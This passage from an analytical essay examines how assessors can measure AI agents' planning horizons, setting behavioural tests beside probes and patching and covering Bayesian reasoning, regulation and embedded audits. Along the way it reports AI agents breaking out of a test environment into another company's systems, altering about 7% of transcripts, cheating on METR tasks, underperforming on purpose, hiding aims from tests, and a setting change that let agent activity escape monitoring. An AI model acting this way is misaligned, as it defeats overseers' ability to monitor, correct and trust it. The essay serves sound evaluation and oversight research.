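odds of a hidden aim after the tests = odds before × P(record | hidden aim) / P(record | no hidden aim)

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden aim, and the agent then passes 100 tests. If the agent would be certain to pass with or without a hidden aim, the fraction equals 1 and the chance stays at 10%, even after 10,000 tests.

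That is an extreme case, because it assumes perfect concealment. If an agent with a hidden aim revealed it in 5% of tests, independently, it would pass all 100 only about 0.6% of the time, and the assessor's 10% would fall below 0.1%. Behavioural tests can therefore be strong evidence that a model has no hidden aim, provided it would conceal such an aim imperfectly. But the tests may not be independent. GPT-5 tended to pass or fail the same task every time, and an agent that conceals its aim in one test may well do so in every similar test. An aim that matters only when a rare opportunity arises, such as finding an administrator's password, might never show in ordinary tests.

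The same reasoning applies to an ability that a model fails to express for innocent reasons, such as a misplaced threshold.

### Whether internal evidence can do this job

To support the third premise, Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind auditing game in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that was denied access to the data. Because of this difference in access, the comparison does not isolate the contribution of the tools.

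They also cite linear probes that caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare, in which case most flags would be wrong. If an agent produced 100,000 outputs in a week and 10 were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of those 10 but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The probe would still be a useful filter, because reviewers could read 1,000 outputs much more easily than 100,000. None of this evidence concerns how far ahead a model plans.

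Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that reads the relevant property, with a score of at least 0.95 on test cases held back from training
- a patching result showing which components produce the behaviour, with a large enough effect when someone removes them
- a comparison showing that the probe direction or the components appeared during safety training and not before

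An independent verifier would set minimum thresholds in advance, reproduce each result on secure hardware without seeing the model's parameters, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. A probe can read information that the model never uses, and a patch can work through a pathway that is normally dormant. It therefore makes sense to require behavioural tests, probes and patches together, because the three are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

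According to Seth and Sankarapu, the strongest objection to using internal evidence is that it could replace weak behavioural assurance with equally weak internal assurance that only looks more scientific. A developer might train a model to have a representation that satisfies the probe but does not affect the model's behaviour. They reply that agreement between independent lines of evidence is harder to fake, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

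The pilot also has a problem that they do not discuss. It covers only claims that the model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. These are claims that a behaviour is present, so a successful pilot would not show how to verify that an agent has no hidden aim, or no plan that reaches past the next few tokens.

Scale is another obstacle, because existing secure hardware can run probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters but cannot yet run full patching on models above 405 billion. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability cannot yet close the gap alone. They would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives through behaviour, or if pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from misaligned ones.

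### Agents that nobody can test safely

If neither kind of evidence can establish that a dangerous tendency is absent, one option is not to build the system. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, recommend this for sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Their main example is an agent trained to maximise a reward that people may at some point withhold. An agent that foresees this can get more reward by preventing people from withholding it, so it has an incentive to remove human control if it gets the chance. They argue that long-term planning agents have this incentive in general, even without this kind of training.

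They think testing is unlikely to uncover such tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control is dangerous, while a test with a fake opportunity is uninformative if the agent recognises that it is fake. They therefore propose that developers should not be allowed to build such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

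Lookahead depth is essential to this argument because the agent's present choice has to depend on the distant prospect of losing its reward. An agent that fixes one fault after another for a week has no such incentive, even if its time horizon is just as long. A ban based on time horizons alone would include many agents that respond only to the latest error message. But no study has found internal proof of a week-long plan, so a ban that required it would currently apply to no agents.

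Controlling resources avoids the need to measure how far ahead a model plans, but it treats every system built with those resources alike. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Overseers can observe these sequences from outside, but a system can carry out a long one without foresight.

Current agents reveal some bad tendencies in tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's tasks. Cohen and colleagues' claim is about agents much better at long-term planning than people, so this is at most a weak objection to it. It does suggest that behavioural tests are still worth running now, and that a decline in visible misbehaviour could mean either that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding misbehaviour better.

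### The claim decides

The third view gives each kind of evidence a limited role:

1. A demonstrated success sets a floor for what an agent can do, and no internal finding lowers it.
2. A worrying finding inside a model is evidence of a problem.
3. Finding nothing inside a model is not yet good evidence that there is no problem.

An assessor who accepted this would add safeguards in response to a worrying internal finding but would not take a null probe result as a reason to remove any.

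The floor applies to the ability to finish tasks with the same tools, not to lookahead depth, which could be close to zero.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda gives the main reason for distrusting a null result. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but proving that no deceptive mechanism exists seems extremely hard. He asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Nobody knows whether a researcher would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out.

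One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address.

The third premise is open to a probabilistic objection. If a probe's alarm should raise the assessor's concern, then the absence of an alarm should lower it at least slightly. The table assumes a 50% prior chance that an agent has a hidden long-range plan, and a probe that falsely flags 5% of agents without one.

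| Share of such plans the probe detects | Chance of a plan after an alarm | Chance of a plan after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 10% | 67% | 49% |

The objection is right in principle. But the effect of a negative probe result depends heavily on the probe's detection rate, and nobody knows this rate for week-long plans in frontier agents. To measure it, researchers would need agents known to have such plans. They could train some deliberately, though a planted plan might be easier to find than one that developed by itself. Until someone does this, an assessor has little basis for choosing between estimates of 5% and 49%. The rule is therefore best understood as applying only until the detection rate is measured.

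Worrying findings need checking as well. If an assessor ran 20 independent probes, each with a 5% false alarm rate, on a harmless agent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An assessor who added a safeguard after every alarm would therefore restrict most harmless agents. It makes more sense to treat an alarm as a reason for further tests, especially interventions and new behavioural scenarios, and to keep temporary safeguards in place until the results are in.

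### Translating hidden states into words

A recent tool makes worrying findings easier to obtain but harder to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary language and another copy to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved a lot of the information.

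Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In a test of investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with access to the method also did better than the baselines.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the tool can invent the thoughts it reports, and that readers cannot trace a given phrase to a specific part of the hidden state. An alarming description such as "the agent is preparing to hide this change" might have come from the surrounding text or from the describing model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their audit findings with independent methods, and an assessor would need to do the same.

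### Where the laboratories stand

On one view, the claim being assessed determines which evidence should govern. Two major laboratories now say something close to this about their own tools. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks as its main goal. The team now works on specific safety problems and measures progress by whether a method helps with them.

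Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features that a person may recognise, were one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and expected probes built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The researchers do not rule out that the more ambitious goal could succeed with more time, but Nanda told Wiblin in an interview that he does not see a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

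Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, because these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that read hidden states, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

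Internal evidence is therefore becoming more necessary as models write down less of their reasoning, but it is not yet reliable enough to base an assessment on. According to Henry, however, the interpretability company Goodfire claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though it describes its audits as preliminary. Even if Goodfire is right about individual neurons, someone would still have to show that understanding them reveals a plan lasting hours.

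### What the rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists long-horizon planning as a capability that can be a source of systemic risk. A developer that signs the Code therefore has to consider how well its model plans. The Code also requires qualified independent outsiders to evaluate models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

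California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also requires them to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This matters for long-horizon agents because developers often use their most capable systems internally first. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an annual independent audit of whether a developer has complied.

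According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, both accept behavioural tests and documentation as evidence, but the underlying claims require more. They think outside experts could partly close the gap under Article 55 if developers gave them secure access, but that SB 53 presumes a kind of access that independent verifiers do not have. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party to determine whether a model was safe, but the governor vetoed it.

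Seth and Sankarapu's reading is partly a judgement about what the laws imply, since SB 53 does not literally require a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge this by separating what satisfies the law from what an outsider could verify. A developer could comply with every reporting duty and leave the public no better able to tell whether its most serious safety claims are true.

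Developers' own frameworks mostly define autonomy by the work a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, set a threshold for AI self-improvement at the point where a model would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant. It put long-range autonomy in a separate group of risks for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. An assessor could test the self-improvement threshold by giving the model research tasks, without knowing how far ahead it plans.

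The frameworks also leave developers considerable discretion over external evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising it "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible".

### Who can look inside

Probing or patching a model requires access to its hidden states, which in practice means having its parameters or working at the company that has them. Most outside evaluators have tested models only through a text-only interface. This is the main reason studies of model internals use open models, while behavioural tests can include the most capable commercial ones.

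Companies have security reasons for the restriction. Charnock and colleagues explain that an attacker who compromised an evaluator's remote access could steal a model's parameters, remove its safeguards or insert a backdoor. They recommend embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees who do similar work. The evaluators could use company computers in supervised rooms, so that sensitive material stays in the building.

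Two assessments of this kind have taken place. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. One flaw METR found was that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. That is useful to know before leaving an agent unsupervised for a week, and METR could find it without knowing how far ahead the agent plans.

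In July and August, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after internal agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the main model involved. According to Henry, they worked largely from about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. METR said it might have missed more skilful alterations. The investigators therefore had to infer the agents' intentions from text that some agents had tried to falsify. Henry found no sign that anyone had examined the model's hidden states.

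The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators get the same access as senior alignment researchers, assess the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The companies and evaluators still have to agree on the terms that will determine whether evaluators can run their own probes and interventions on frontier agents.

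For assessors without that access, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its hidden states. This may help answer questions about the inputs, such as whether they look like a test, but it is a poor way to find out how far ahead the larger model plans. Even models of similar size can differ, as Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B did when researchers patched the line break in their couplets.

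## How to resolve a particular disagreement

If a behavioural test and an internal probe give conflicting results for the same model, the next step is to work out what could have caused the conflict and which further test would tell the possible causes apart.

### Common patterns

| What the tests show | Likeliest explanations | Next test | Effect on the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a future output, but interventions have no effect and behaviour looks short-sighted | Predictable text, or a copy that the model doesn't use | Compare the probe with a text-only predictor, then patch several positions at once | Almost none |
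| Interventions show a plan at work, but behaviour looks short-sighted | A later part of the model overrides the plan, elicitation was weak, or the model underperformed on purpose | Elicit harder, and vary what the model believes depends on its score | Raise it |
| The agent finishes long tasks, but its internal horizon is short | Feedback, written notes, or an internal study of the wrong model or moment | Remove or edit the notes, and use tasks where mistakes show up late | Keep the behavioural estimate of what the agent can finish, and leave its foresight open |
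| The model writes out deep lines of play but makes shallow choices | It ignores the deep lines, or its early verdicts already reflect them | Reverse the outcome of one deep line and let the model continue | Lower the estimate of foresight slightly |
| Neither method finds anything | The model lacks the ability, or both tests are too weak | Try both methods on a model known to plan, then fine-tune | Lower it, by an amount that depends on how often the tests miss real plans |

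*Where's the Plan?* reports that, in rhyming couplets, probes can read information that the model apparently doesn't use. A result like this shouldn't much change the estimate of how far ahead the model plans, but it is a reason to test again after further training, which could teach the model to use the information it already represents.

An overridden plan is more worrying because a small change could lead the model to act on it. Sandmann and colleagues recovered most of Leela's forgotten puzzles by steering the network away from safe play. The assessor should therefore ask whether anything in the deployment, such as a search program or a prompt that encourages risk-taking, could have a similar effect.

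Chen and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning in four-in-a-row went more moves deep than its choices reflected. Someone who reads that reasoning may overestimate how far ahead the model plans when it chooses a move.

When an agent finishes long tasks despite a short internal horizon, the software around it, called the scaffold, may explain why. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents and found that researchers often confuse three properties: how many steps a task needs, how much text the model can take in at once, and whether information persists between steps or sessions. A scaffold can carry a model through a task with many steps by summarising the work as it goes, even if the model can read only a little text at a time. The survey lists how to divide credit between model and scaffold as an open problem. Removing the agent's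 notes is a fairly direct test, since a collapse in performance would show that the agent was relying on them.

### A procedure

These steps apply to all the patterns, in this order:

1. Use the same model, prompts and tasks for every measurement.
2. Express the results in the same unit.
3. Choose the baselines before seeing any results.
4. Don't count a probe result as evidence of planning until a causal test supports it.
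5. Don't count a behavioural failure as evidence of inability until stronger elicitation has also failed.
6. Report a range instead of one number.

The first step is to match the conditions of the two tests, because this takes little work and may remove the disagreement. A behavioural test with written reasoning and a probe of the same model without it measure two different systems. Matching is often impossible with published results because many papers don't report the conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, and only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date of the evaluation.

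Hours and tokens can't be converted into each other, so both tests need to measure planning distance in the same unit, one that suits the task. For the agent that moves a shop's records to a new database, the unit could be a subtask, such as copying the customers or converting the dates. In the behavioural test, the researcher changes a consequence in the fourth subtask and checks whether the agent's choice in the first one changes. In the internal test, the researcher instead patches the hidden states that represent this consequence when the agent makes its first choice.

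The researcher should fix the baselines early because the encoded horizon depends on them. The researcher should also decide in advance how large an effect an intervention must have to count.

### Elicitation by sampling

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to let it work for longer or try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

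1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a model that solves a task 10% of the time would solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Real gains are usually smaller because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual and let them submit many answers (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, on the four benchmarks scored pass-or-fail. The token column compares the top of the usual published range with the larger budget.

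| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 | +14.4 |

Extra tokens raised scores on the software benchmarks only a little, probably because the usual budgets there are already large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so testing with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance against the amount of computation and comparing models at equal budgets.

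A task counted as solved if any submission was correct, so the scores apply only where somebody can recognise the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit has worked. In a test of lookahead, however, the researcher should give the model more time to think before it commits to a choice, without telling it the outcome.

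### Elicitation by tools and scaffolding

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, another had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points, or 14 if runs affected by a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points.

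Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but this did not hold consistently. On the harder tasks, Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than the two smaller Claude models did. Some of this may be due to tools, since the simple scaffold had a different set from the other two. Even so, an assessor who tests an agent in one scaffold and deploys it in another could easily misjudge it. Starace notes that, for similar reasons, METR treats its own time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

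### Elicitation by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches, fine-tuning the model and prompting a "helpful-only" version of it.

The gains from extra training and tools depend on what was limiting the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained the open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its biology scores rose substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse the web. Its cybersecurity scores barely changed, since it had never refused those tasks and browsing rarely helped. Other methods, including repeated sampling at each step, added no more than four points. Most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses,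 such as managing time poorly and abandoning promising approaches too early, which would also hurt an agent on a long task.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested ways to elicit an ability from models trained to reveal it only when given a password. According to their summary, fine-tuning without the password worked best, adding examples to the prompt worked reasonably well, and steering was not effective. Steering did work on Leela, so an assessor shouldn't rely on one method.

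Fine-tuning may also teach the model something new, and the size of the change to the model can help show whether it did. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. A few dozen parameters can hardly encode a general method for planning, so a large gain from such a small change suggests that the model already had most of the ability. *Bits That Count* similarly finds that when training elicits an ability instead of teaching it, a few bits of information in a single example can often bring out much of a model's performance.

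A related method may help when neither behavioural nor internal tests find anything. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a bad habit, such as ignoring flaws in the user's reasoning, that appeared only when the prompt said nobody would review the response. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from controls without the habit. The researchers then trained both groups on open examples of the behaviour while updating only about 5% of the parameters. The models with the hidden habit learned to show it more strongly than the controls did. Updating too many parameters removed the difference because every model could learn the behaviour.

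A researcher could run the same comparison for planning, using a control model known to lack foresight. Kane and colleagues studied behaviours that all the models were capable of, so it is unclear whether the method would work for an ability that some models lack. They also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### An invented calculation

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether an agent can plan more than ten subtasks ahead. All the numbers here are invented. The assessor starts with a 30% chance that it can. The agent then fails a behavioural test, which would happen 20% of the time if it had the ability and 95% of the time if it did not. The chance that it has the ability is now

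(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

The assessor can follow this with either a probe or a patching experiment.

| Result after the behavioural failure | Probability if the agent can plan that far | Probability if it can't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive probe | 0.9 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Positive patching result | 0.6 | 0.05 | 52% |

Patching misses 40% of planners, more than the probe does, but a positive patching result is much stronger evidence. Most agents without the ability would also test positive on the probe, so a positive probe result multiplies the odds that an agent is a planner by only 1.5. Patching seldom gives a false positive, so its positive result multiplies them by 12.

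The 52% estimate depends heavily on the assumed 5% false positive rate for patching. If the rate were 20%, perhaps because patching activates dormant pathways, the estimate would be 21%, and if it were 2%, the estimate would be 73%. An assessor who is unsure of the rate should therefore report something like 20% to 75%. The estimate also depends on elicitation. If the agent still failed under better elicitation, where a capable agent would fail only 5% of the time, the original 30% would fall to about 2% instead of 8%.

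It would be wrong to multiply the odds by both 1.5 and 12 if both internal tests came out positive. This would give 62%, but it counts some of the evidence twice. When patching the representation of a distant subtask changes the agent's choice, a decent probe will usually be able to read that representation as well. The right factor for the probe is

P(positive probe | positive patch, can plan) / P(positive probe | positive patch, can't plan)

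If both probabilities are close to 1, the probe adds almost nothing and the estimate stays near 52%. For the same reason, the patching probabilities in the table should be the rates among agents that have already failed the behavioural test.

Treating three failed tests as independent would lower the 30% estimate to 0.4%. But if all three tests use the same scaffold, and a capable agent would fail only if that scaffold were faulty, it would fail all three or none. Three failures would then be about as much evidence as one, and the estimate would stay around 8%.

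### A review of a real safety case

Reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case ran into these problems when weighing its evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence that a safety case can use, including tests, evidence about mechanisms, expert judgement and records from operation.

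DeepMind's case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. It supported the claim about Gemini with five behavioural tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

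*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, reviewed the safety case. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule relies on this comparison, and philosophers call the study of it confirmation theory. The reviewers graded their answers in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

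The reviewers found moderate confirmation that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacked them in deployment. One reason was that the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers thought the set amounted to about three distinct tests. One stealth test measured long-range strategy, but a model that was good at hiding its actions could still fail it by planning or exploring badly.

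The two reviewers who did this exercise valued it because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they said the outputs were "not directly useful". The team published no point estimates in its main text because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence were not independent, and most of the disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The invented calculation has the same weakness, since a real dispute would mostly be about the 0.05 rather than the arithmetic. Asking how an agent could fail a test despite having the ability is useful even if nobody can put a probability on the answer.

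The reviewers mainly objected that the tests might not represent deployment. The stealth tests mostly examined the model by itself, while a deployed agent would also have tools, permissions and other software around it. Most of the awareness tests lasted a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up in an agent's memory over many sessions. DeepMind had acknowledged that its tests might be too difficult or too specific, and that better scaffolding could change the results, but maintained that its conclusion would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. They judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as exploratory research.

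Barrett and colleagues also criticised DeepMind for testing situational awareness without using interpretability or elicitation methods designed to bring out hidden abilities. The tests recorded only what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model without situational awareness from one that had it but did not act on it.

Only some of the reviewers' routes to severe harm require planning. In one scenario, an agent escapes from a badly configured test environment, which the reviewers thought would require long-horizon planning and cybersecurity skill. In another, a coding assistant makes a faulty change that a human approves, which requires only the ability to write and modify code. A low estimate of how far ahead the model plans would be reassuring about the first scenario but not the second.

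### The missing study

No published study appears to have measured internal and behavioural horizons on the same agents across tasks of different lengths. Without one, nobody knows whether a used horizon of six tokens, or of three subtasks, predicts anything about an agent's success on a day-long task.

Such a study would need open models, so that researchers could read and change the hidden states. It might run ten or more, from several families and of various sizes, in the same scaffold. The tasks could range from ones that take people a few minutes to ones that take several days. Each task should have two versions of equal length. In one, the agent learns about each mistake soon after making it. In the other, an early choice, such as the storage format in the database task, causes trouble only when it is too late to fix. The agents would attempt both versions with and without written notes.

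The researchers would calculate a time horizon for each version and measure lookahead depth by changing one distant consequence at a time. They would use probes and patching at the same decisions to estimate the encoded and used horizons in subtasks. Saving every hidden state would be impractical. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers at each position, so a run of a million tokens would produce about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. They would have to choose the important decisions in advance and save only the states around those.

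A correlation between the two kinds of horizon would be hard to interpret. Larger models tend to do better on most measures, so the horizons could rise together even if neither affected the other. With only ten models, a correlation would also have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test should instead be whether the internal horizon predicts success on new tasks better than model size and general benchmark scores do.

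Comparing runs of a single model would be more informative. If the internal horizon measures foresight, runs in which the model uses a longer horizon at the early choice should succeed more often on tasks where mistakes show up late, but not much more often on tasks with quick feedback. Researchers could then remove the representation of the distant consequence and see whether success falls only on the tasks where mistakes show up late. They should also include some models trained to plan a known number of subtasks ahead, to find out how often the internal methods miss a real plan.

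If the internal horizon predicted success in both versions, an assessor could use it to help judge tasks that are too long or dangerous to run. If it predicted success only in the version where mistakes show up late, it would be a useful measure of foresight but not a substitute for the time horizon. This result is perhaps the most likely, given how much agents rely on feedback. If it predicted success in neither version, a short internal horizon would not justify relaxing safeguards, and a long one would be only a weak reason to add them.

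A result from open models might not hold for the strongest commercial ones. Evaluators inside a company could check by repeating a smaller version of the experiment on a frontier agent, perhaps with a few dozen tasks and only the most important decisions.
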